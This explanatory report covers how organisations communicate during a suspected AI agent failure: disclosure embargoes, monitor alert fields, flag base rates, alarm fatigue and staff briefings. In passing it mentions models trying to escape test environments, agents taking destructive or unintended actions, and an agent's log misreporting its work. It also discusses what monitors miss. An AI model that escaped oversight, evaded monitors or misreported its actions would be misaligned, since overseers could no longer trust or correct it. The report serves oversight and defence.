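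Ben Grubb reconstructed in the *Sydney Morning Herald* who had known about the Heartbleed bug before it was made public. Google, Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook had already protected their own systems. Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter and Cisco learned of it when the public did, at the same time as attackers. The next day, researchers could read Yahoo users' passwords from the company's servers. An intruder also took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

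*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report in which two anonymous sources said that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and used it, which the agency denied. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded before the vulnerability was announced and found no sign of attacks. The first attack they saw came within 22 hours of the announcement. Their recordings covered only a few networks, so they could have missed a careful attacker.

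The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown lasted seven months. These flaws in computer processors could let one program read another's memory, which was a serious problem for cloud companies because their customers share machines. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux's developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an odd change that would slow computers down. An AMD engineer then wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and hinted at the reason. The technology news site *The Register* outlined the problem on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws a day later.

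Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke because it knew of no attacks. Many smaller cloud companies and the makers of the OpenBSD operating system also learned from the news. So did the CERT Coordination Center, which at first advised that a full fix meant replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. People outside an embargo may have to give advice the moment it ends, and their advice will be worse if they have had no time to prepare. Even with seven months to prepare, Intel had to ask customers on 22 January to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart.

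It is hard to estimate how long a software flaw will stay secret. At RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) studied about 200 privately held flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of these within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated that a second party finds 15–20% within a year. The estimates may differ partly because collectors keep flaws they expect others to miss. Both come from a time when people did most of the searching, and AI models that search faster will probably shorten the time a flaw stays secret.

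### When everyone needs the fix at once

Some incidents leave no time for an embargo. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had affected 8.5 million devices, and many could not stay running long enough to receive a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode, often after typing in a long recovery key, then delete the file and restart the machine.

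CrowdStrike's chief executive announced that a faulty update, not a cyberattack, had caused the outage. The company first posted the recovery steps behind a customer login, then published them openly. Publishing them was the right choice because hospitals and airlines needed them within hours and they revealed little that an attacker could use.

Fraudsters imitated the instructions instead. Within about a day, somebody was sending CrowdStrike's Latin American customers malware in a file called "crowdstrike-hotfix.zip". By 22 July another group was circulating a Word document that copied Microsoft's recovery instructions and installed a program for stealing passwords.

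Secrecy would have done little to prevent this, because the outage was on every news channel and worried customers were searching for help. Customers could protect themselves only if they knew where the genuine instructions would appear, and CrowdStrike had to tell them that during the outage. The insurer could tell its claims handlers before any incident that instructions to pause the agent will always appear on one internal page, and that they can confirm them by calling a particular number.

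### Whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website, to measure how quickly vendors released fixes. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment, which suggests that publicity puts pressure on vendors.

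Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers leave for attackers to find. Flaws that had been published and fixed attracted more attacks on average than flaws that were still secret or lacked a fix. When a vendor published a fix for a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. One explanation is that attackers study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who have not installed the fix.

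Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) used attack data to compare fully disclosed flaws with flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought attacks earlier and spread them to more targets, but did not change their total volume. It therefore matters most to organisations that are slow to install fixes. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) found a much larger effect using data from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy did not protect the earliest victims, who did not know what to look for, but the study cannot show how often secrecy prevents attacks altogether, because its sample contains only flaws that attackers had already found.

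Two experiments tested direct warnings to operators. About three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues emailed a random half of the operators whose servers were still vulnerable. Of those emailed, 39.5% patched, compared with 26.8% of those who had not yet received a warning. Frank Li and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, varied the wording and recipients of their warnings. The warnings worked best when they went directly to the network's own contacts and included the details in the message itself. Most recipients still did nothing, and reminders did not help.

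All of this suggests informing operators directly and in detail, and being more careful about publishing details. But the studies are old, and they concern software with a fix that works for everyone. An attacker with a current AI model can probably turn a published fix into a working attack much faster than one in 2003 could. The insurer may also have no fix to install, and its claims handlers may have to catch errors by reading letters.

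### The cryptography dispute of 2026

The most recent test of these methods began on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published the first of two sets of findings that people have often confused. This set concerns lattices, the mathematics behind much of the new "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's AI had found an attack on certain types of lattice. According to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical proportions to threaten systems in use.

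In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected systems, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did say that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat.

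By then the warnings had caused confusion. On 2 December NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two statements can both be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but readers had to work that out themselves. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) described an "information vacuum" in which fears spread that banks were days from exposure. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that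 cryptocurrency prices plunged.

NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*), but didn't tell them why. Outsiders promptly used the list to guess at the reason. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet relies on. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", in the technical sense cryptographers use. Officials have confirmed neither account. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the facts have promised secrecy, and he fears that everyone else will rush an upgrade that can knock out important systems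 if done badly.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether the research should continue. The *New York Times* reported that NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. On 8 December NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

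Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and she thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports that view. But cautious disclosure does not fully address the fear of theft, because a spy can steal unpublished results. Better laboratory security would address that fear more directly than a pause, and both companies say they have tightened theirs.

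Withholding the cause was easier to defend here than in most incidents because a remedy already existed. An operator can move to post-quantum encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. But a bank with thousands of systems cannot switch them all at once, and it would choose a better order if it knew which encryption methods were weakest.

### A cost comparison for the insurer

The incident commander at the insurer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The commander can give the claims handlers a full explanation of what seems to be wrong with the agent and which errors the monitor is missing, or just instruct them to check every letter and payment by hand. The simple arithmetic below compares these options, using only invented numbers.

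Suppose the failure has a 0.4 probability of being real and would cost $300,000, an expected loss of $120,000. Staff given a full explanation would prevent 60% of this loss, or $72,000. Staff given only the instruction would prevent 45%, or $54,000, because they would not know where to look hardest. There is a 0.6 probability that nothing is wrong, in which case the extra checking wastes $15,000. That is an expected cost of $9,000, whichever message the commander sends.

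The remaining risk comes from leaks and depends on whether an attacker is watching. The bare instruction carries this risk too, because an attacker can draw conclusions from it, as Valsorda did from the NSA's list.

| | Full explanation | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $72,000 | $54,000 |
| Needless action | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| Leaks, no attacker | −$10,000 | −$1,000 |
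| **Net benefit, no attacker** | **$53,000** | **$44,000** |
| Leaks, attacker watching | −$200,000 | −$20,000 |
| **Net benefit, attacker watching** | **−$137,000** | **$25,000** |

The full explanation is worth $9,000 more than the bare instruction when there is no attacker. If an attacker is watching, sending the full explanation is worse than sending nothing, but the bare instruction is still worth sending. The commander rarely knows whether an attacker is watching. On these numbers, the two messages are equally good when the chance of an attacker is about 5%, and the bare instruction is better when the chance is higher. An insurer that pays claims automatically might well put the chance above 5%.

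The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the failure had only a 0.1 probability of being real, both messages would lose money even with no attacker, because most of the checking would be wasted. The table also counts only the insurer's costs. Policyholders who are wrongly refused and garages that go unpaid lose money too, and including their losses would favour whichever message prevents more errors.

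The commander can also send an intermediate message that mentions the 09:00 update and the wrong clauses but not the monitor's weaknesses. If this raised prevention to 55% and leaks cost $2,000 without an attacker and $25,000 with one, the net benefit would be $55,000 or $32,000 respectively, higher than for either of the other messages in both situations. This works because a claims handler mostly needs to know what the errors look like, while a fraudster mostly wants to know what the monitor misses. NSA could not separate the information as easily, because defenders most needed the name of the weak algorithm, and an attacker would most want to know it too.

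## What an automated alert should say

By eleven o'clock, most of the messages the insurer's claims handlers have received about the agent have come from the monitor. Somebody chose their wording months ago, without knowing that an update would arrive this morning. An automated alert can reach a claims handler before the incident commander has written anything, but it can contain only what its designers set it up to include.

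OpenAI publishes a field-by-field description of the alerts it sends to companies that build products on its models, so these alerts are a good example.

### From the flag to the operator

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its documentation for developers, describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, which means that the agent carries on working during the review. Suppose the insurer's agent ran on one of the monitored models and opened medical records that it did not need for a claim. The alert would travel like this:

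1. The monitor flags the conversation. If OpenAI also blocks it, the insurer's software receives an error in place of the model's next answer, or partway through it.
2. OpenAI sends a webhook, an automatic message from one company's server to another's. It contains an alert ID, a time and the type of event, but no details of what happened.
3. The insurer's server checks the signature, to make sure that the message came from OpenAI, and acknowledges it.
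4. The server uses the alert ID to request the alert itself. For this it needs a key that belongs to the same project and has permission to read safety alerts.
5. OpenAI returns a short record with a category of concern, the name of the model, the IDs of the request and the response, and a marker for whether it registered a block.
6. The insurer's engineers look up those IDs in their own records to find out which claim the agent was working on and what it did.

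OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the possible categories: potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, and "other". The record also has a field for the reason, which OpenAI describes as "customer-safe" and derives from the category. This field is null (empty) for requests under zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not keep the customer's data. Those customers miss very little, since the reason in OpenAI's sample only restates the category, potentially unintended data access, as a sentence.

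The insurer would learn from this alert that its agent may have opened data it should not have, but would have to work out whose data it was and what had looked wrong. OpenAI does not explain why the alert includes so little. One advantage is that anyone who intercepts the webhook learns almost nothing. A fuller reason might also show an attacker what the monitor looks for. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, people who use ChatGPT directly can usually open a "Review findings" page with a full explanation, although OpenAI cannot offer one in some cases, such as on mobile. Developers may also find more information in the error their software receives than in the alert.

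Some failures produce no alert. OpenAI does not apply this monitoring to requests through Chat Completions, one of its two main interfaces for developers. It monitors requests through the other, the Responses API, but can stop a conversation automatically only if the request uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. Alerts about employees' use of ChatGPT go through a separate webhook, which only the owner of the company's workspace can set up. OpenAI also warns that its monitor can miss problems and that the alerts are not a complete audit history. If the insurer's engineers see no alerts, they should first check that they would have received one.

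### What "paused" leaves open

The "request_paused" field is the most likely to mislead an operator. A value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block. It does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone has reversed what the agent had already done.

Suppose the agent tells the insurer's payment system at 11:02:10 to pay a garage, and the money leaves two seconds later. The monitor finishes its review at 11:02:30 and OpenAI registers a block. The alert then has "request_paused" set to "true", but the garage already has the money. The payment system may be holding five more payments that the agent requested before the block, and it will send them unless someone cancels them. A claims handler who saw "paused" and moved on to the next flag would miss both the completed payment and the five waiting to go out.

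When the monitor stops a conversation, OpenAI tells developers that their software should stop taking further actions for that conversation and should not automatically retry the blocked work. Developers should keep the IDs and the records of what the agent did. The person responsible for the task should then compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it has already made. Developers generally cannot resume a stopped conversation. ChatGPT users sometimes can, and OpenAI tells them to leave the task stopped if they cannot decide whether continuing is appropriate.

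This is good advice, but it is in the documentation rather than the alert. The claims handler probably hasn't read it, though the engineer who set up the webhook probably has.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an alert that comes earlier than OpenAI's. A classifier watches the company's test environments for models that try to escape or unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. That person knows the flagged action did not happen, though earlier ones may still need checking. The disadvantage is that actions have to wait for the check. Anthropic's alert goes to people who run tests, not to customers, and the company has not said what the alert contains, so only its timing can be compared with OpenAI's.

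The insurer could use both methods. It could hold payments until the monitor has checked them, and check changes to claim files afterwards, because a file change is easier to undo than a payment.

### How often an alert is right

The insurer's own monitor flags 95% of the agent's wrong actions and only 1% of its correct ones, but most of its flags on a normal day are still false. The table shows why. It assumes that 1 action in 1,000 is normally wrong and that the 09:00 update has raised this to 1 in 50.

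| Out of 20,000 actions a day | Normally | If the update caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 20 | 400 |
| Correct actions | 19,980 | 19,600 |
| True flags (95% of wrong actions) | 19 | 380 |
| False flags (1% of correct actions) | 200 | 196 |
| **Share of flags that are real** | **9%** | **66%** |
| Wrong actions without a flag | 1 | 20 |

Correct actions normally outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, so flagging just 1% of them produces about ten times as many flags as the wrong actions do. A flag multiplies the odds that an action is wrong by 95, because wrong actions are flagged 95% of the time and correct ones 1% of the time. The starting odds depend on the base rate of wrong actions. They are normally 1 to 999, and a flag raises them to 95 to 999, a probability of about 9%. After the update they start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 95 to 49, or 66%.

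The claims handler sees the same alert in both cases. A handler who has not heard about the update has learned from experience that about ten in eleven flags are false, and may keep dismissing them on a morning when two in three are real.

The handler doesn't need to be sure that the update is to blame. If there is a 10% chance that it raised the error rate this much, the probability that a given flag is real is 22%, more than double the usual figure. If the chance is 50%, the probability that the flag is real is also 50%. The number of flags is also evidence, because the monitor would produce 576 a day instead of 219 if the update had raised the error rate. If the agent works at a steady pace around the clock, that means about 48 flags between nine and eleven o'clock instead of 18. A handler who sees only a few flags might not notice the increase, but a counter in the alert would make it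 obvious.

All of this assumes that the monitor catches new kinds of error as reliably as old ones. If it caught only half of the 400 wrong actions, half of its flags would be real and 200 errors a day would get through. The monitor normally misses about one wrong action a day, so if it flagged neither of the two letters with the wrong clause, the insurer should suspect that it is missing a new kind of error.

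*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports what may be a real case of this base-rate effect. AI "judges" flagged faults in AI-generated video advertisements, and five reviewers decided which flags to accept. The reviewers accepted 75% of one judge's flags about how a scene showed the product. But when people who could not see the flags labelled other advertisements, only 46% of that judge's flags were correct. The paper's explanation is that the reviewers' batch probably had more faulty scenes, since the judge flagged 70% of its scenes, compared with 47% in the other set. The flags may also have influenced the reviewers. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the flags were hidden, but nearly as many as the others when they were visible. Still, the reviewers rejected 153 of another judge's 187 flags about pronunciation.

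Setting the monitor to flag fewer actions would reduce false flags, but it would also miss more errors. Suppose the insurer adjusted it to flag 80% of wrong actions and 0.2% of correct ones. On a normal day it would produce 16 true flags and 40 false ones, so 29% of its flags would be real, and it would miss four errors instead of one. After a bad update it would miss 80 errors instead of 20.

The errors that remain may also be harder for people to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) studied people who checked matches made by face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting the share of them that reviewers caught fell by more than half. Two strangers whom a strict system confuses probably look very alike, which may explain the drop. An insurer that reduces the number of flags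 should therefore give its handlers more time for each one.

### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals have long dealt with alarms that are mostly false. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, including silent text messages, and an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. About 11% were real, close to the insurer's 9% on a normal day. Even real alarms often required no action. Of 168 that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

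Staff who hear this many alarms can stop noticing them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues cite a patient who died in a US hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The San Francisco study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue and have not established exactly how it depends on the number of alarms.

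*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) describes a laboratory experiment that measured the response directly. Thirty-two students had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and press a key whenever its value left a safe range. These failures occurred in half of the trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an automatic aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One group's aid was perfect. Another group's aid caught every failure but gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The last group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told students with an imperfect aid which kind of mistake to expect.

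| Aid | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds |
| Frequent false alarms | 1.91 seconds |
| Frequent misses | 0.88 seconds |

The two imperfect aids were right equally often, but the one that gave false alarms hurt performance more. Students who used it were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They also did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they no longer trusted its silence either. Yet 56% of this aid's alarms (40 of 72) were real, a much higher share than for the insurer's monitor on a normal day.

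Some of the delay was sensible because the students were checking the gauge before responding, just as a claims handler should check a flag. The groups were also very small, and the students had seconds to respond, whereas a handler has minutes. But the experiment suggests that false alarms can do harm even when the monitor catches every error.

False alarms can also lead experts to dismiss real warnings. Petrov's reasoning about his satellites carried this risk. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic flags on faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, so the environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

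### What explanations and accuracy figures do

One way to address operators' distrust of an alert they have seen go wrong is to tell them why it goes wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given the explanation also relied on the aid more.

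However, the students did so "even when the trust was unwarranted". An explanation made mistakes seem understandable, but it did not help them judge how many to expect. If the insurer's alert said only that "unusual claims can confuse the monitor", the handlers might excuse the monitor's mistakes more readily, whether or not it was reliable. They also need to know how often the monitor is right.

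*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) included that figure in a trial conducted for Microsoft. The trial tested a Microsoft product, an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 security analysts judged 25 emails. The trial randomly assigned 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts and short reasons, and told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Every set of emails included one harmless email that the agent had supposedly called malicious and one malicious email that it had supposedly cleared.

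The agent's mistakes misled analysts more when it wrongly cleared an email than when it raised a false alarm. Analysts who saw its verdicts missed the wrongly cleared email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. They accepted the false alarm 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

The trial cannot show what the accuracy figures contributed, because the same analysts also received the verdicts, the reasons and a queue sorted by risk. Each analyst saw only one example of each planted mistake. Bono concludes that having people review emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. That is reasonable while the agent rarely misses anything. The insurer does much the same with unflagged actions, and normally only one of those a day is wrong.

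After the update, 20 unflagged actions a day would be wrong. That is still only about 1 in 970, so the handlers would waste most of their time if they checked every unflagged action. They could instead check a sample of the unflagged letters that cite a policy clause, where they have already seen errors. Because these letters have no flags, a person has to brief the handlers to check them.

### The fields an alert needs

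The insurer can give its claims handlers a much better alert than the one OpenAI would send, because its server receives that alert first and its engineers can add information that no developer would have. The example below is for a flag that the insurer's own monitor raised at 11:05.

| Field | What the claims handler reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor observed | The letter on claim 48213 cites clause 14. The policy has no clause 14. | The monitor |
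| How often such alerts are right | Handlers confirmed 12 of the last 20 flags. The usual number is 2. | Handlers' recent decisions |
| What changed recently | The developer updated the model at 09:00. We don't know whether this caused the error. | The developer's notice |
| What the agent has already done | Letter not posted. Payment of $640 sent at 10:52. | Mail and payment records |
| What to do | Hold the letter. Compare the clause with the policy. Do not ask the agent to rewrite it. | The incident commander |
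| Whom to call | Claims incident desk, extension 4100 | The staff rota |

An alert should state specifically what the monitor observed, rather than rely on the agent's account. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that connects AI models to their tools, recommends that when this software asks a person to approve an action, it should put its own warning above the agent's description, because an agent can calmly justify a dangerous command.

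For the accuracy figure, the insurer should use the share of recent flags that turned out to be real. A statement that the monitor "catches 95% of errors" would be true on every day in the table above, but a handler could easily take it to mean that 95% of flags are real. The share of real flags also changes automatically with the error rate. If 9% of flags were real, there would be almost no chance of finding 12 real ones among 20. The figure depends on handlers judging flags correctly, so somebody should recheck a few of the flags they dismissed.

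Recent changes belong in the alert even when nobody has connected them to the problem, because of the arithmetic above. The insurer can automatically include a line about each update for a day or two afterward. If the line were permanent, handlers would soon stop reading it.

The fourth field should describe the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that program does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human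 Interaction Problem* (2026) found that requests in commercial products mostly show only the command, which programmers can often judge but other people usually cannot. Some requests showed only a question about whether to allow the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action. In the insurer's alert, this would mean stating whether the bank can still recall the $640.

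The insurer should take this information from its mail and payment systems, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. When one participant ordered food with it, the agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

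The instruction "review this letter" is too vague. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of it with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. The insurer's alert therefore tells the operator to compare the clause with the policy, which would settle the question.

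An alert should include a telephone number for cases that its instruction does not cover. For example, a handler told to check a clause in a letter may find that the clause is correct but the letter is addressed to the wrong person. The handler then needs to reach someone who can pause the agent. The alert should name a desk that is always staffed rather than an individual, who may be unavailable.

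### Whether more text slows people down

The six fields come to about 75 words. If the extra text took ten seconds to read per flag, the insurer's handlers would together spend 37 more minutes reading on a normal day with 219 flags, and 96 more on a bad day with 576. That added time matters, but it is small compared with the time they already spend on false flags.

Longer explanations do not always take longer to use. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a study in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated security alerts with four kinds of explanation.

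| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the AI's verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

People who read two or three sentences were faster and more accurate than people who saw only a bar. When optional reasons were added to the bar, people took less than a second longer and their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. But each participant judged only four alerts of each kind, and Rajhans warns against generalising from so small a study. Less experienced participants also tended to trust the written reasons too much.

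Too much text can do harm. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors when they had to read the full record of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A neat alert could likewise make the claims handlers more confident when they miss an error, which is another reason to give them a specific check.

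The insurer can reduce reading time by putting the instruction first, the observation second, and the rest in a fixed order, so that an experienced handler knows where to look. If a decision has to be made within seconds, even this is too much to read, and the insurer should have its software hold the action until a person has had time to look at it.

The insurer would have to test how much text works best for these handlers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that research on how people do it at work is only beginning. In an ordinary week, the insurer could give half of its handlers the short alert and half the longer one, plant some letters with known errors, and compare how many each group catches and how long each takes.

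## Briefing frontline staff during a suspected failure

The alert at 11:05 is about one letter on one claim. A claims handler who reads it still does not know whether the other letters in the queue are safe, whether anyone has called the developer, or who would object if the agent stopped for an hour. The monitor cannot provide this information, so a person has to, usually before anyone can explain the errors.

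### The procedure

Much of the standard procedure comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, which Google developed. Google's engineers modelled their handling of incidents on the Incident Command System, which firefighters in California devised in the 1970s after crews from different agencies had struggled to work together. For a suspected AI failure, the steps are:

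1. Name one incident commander and tell staff who it is.
2. Send staff a first notice within about 15 minutes, before anyone knows the cause.
3. Keep what people have observed separate from what they think it means.
4. State what staff may stop on their own authority.
5. Give the time of the next update, and send it then even if there is no news.
6. Correct earlier statements openly.

Microsoft advised in 2026 that the commander need not be the deepest technical expert, because the job is to combine what the experts report and make decisions. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides on generative-AI incidents from Google's Trust & Safety team, likewise recommends a single owner who sets priorities, along with a central hub that runs the main communication channels, keeps one live document as the "source of truth" and notifies executives. Site reliability engineers often divide this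 work among a commander who makes decisions, an operations lead who makes all changes to the system, and a communications lead who writes the updates. The insurer could have a claims team leader write the updates, since that person knows what a handler sees on the screen, and leave its best engineer free to read logs.

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, recommends declaring an incident if a second team has to help, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. The insurer already needs the developer's help, so it should declare one. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation does little harm, while a late one can do a great deal. This applies to a telephone call to the commander, but less to an order to check every letter, because needless checking costs money and staff who have been through several false alarms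 may respond more slowly to the next.

The 15-minute target is a judgement, but arithmetic supports it. The agent takes about 14 actions a minute. If one in 50 is wrong, it makes about four mistakes in 15 minutes and 17 in an hour. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour while it investigates.

### The first notice

The commander takes charge at 11:00, so the first notice is due at 11:15. Here is a poor version beside a good one.

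| | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Important information about AI quality | 11:15: Hold all agent letters that cite a policy clause |
| What has happened | This morning's model update has caused some quality issues with the claims agent. | This morning the agent wrote at least three letters that cite the wrong policy clause. We don't know why. The developer updated the model at 09:00, which may or may not be connected. |
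| What to do | Please be extra vigilant when reviewing the agent's work. | Hold every letter that cites a clause, even if it has no flag. Compare the clause with the policy. Post the letter only if they match. |
| What staff may stop | Please avoid disrupting service. Speak to your manager if you have concerns. | You can pause the agent yourself if it is about to send money or personal details to the wrong person, or if anything else looks seriously wrong. Press Pause, then call 4100. Nobody will blame you for a false alarm. |
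| What to rely on | The agent has confirmed that all payments are correct. | Do not ask the agent whether its work is correct. Use the policy, the mail log and the payment records. |
| What happens next | We will share more information in due course. | Helen Marsh is in charge. The next update is at 12:00 on the incident page, even if we have learned nothing new. |

A handler can act on the good subject line without opening the message. Because it includes the time, anyone who reads it at two o'clock can tell that a newer message probably exists.

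The poor version presents a guess about the update as a fact. Handlers who believe it may trust letters the agent wrote before 09:00, and engineers may stop looking for other causes. The good version also mentions the update but makes clear that nobody has connected it to the errors. Microsoft similarly recommends telling people what is known, what is only suspected, and what the team is doing about both.

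Telling handlers to "be extra vigilant" doesn't give them anything specific to do. A better instruction is to hold each letter until someone has compared its clause with the policy. The delay rarely matters, because few letters are so urgent that they can't wait an hour. This instruction also covers letters without flags, and staff can follow it without being told which errors the monitor tends to miss.

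Handlers need permission to stop the agent themselves, because a payment may go out while they look for a manager. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power. Any of them can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team leader cannot solve the problem in time. At the insurer, the permission is useful only if each handler's screen has a working pause button. Restarting should be the commander's decision, because a mistaken restart may send out more wrong payments, whereas a mistaken pause delays some claims.

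Giving handlers a fixed time for the next update lets them get on with their work. If they are told only to expect news "in due course", they will phone to ask for it. Microsoft argues that people tolerate problems but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control. This is a lesson from practice rather than a research finding, but it is a good reason to name the commander.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

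The history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of giving operators a procedure without explaining the mechanism behind it. The commander could shorten the notice by including only the instructions, but this would create the same danger.

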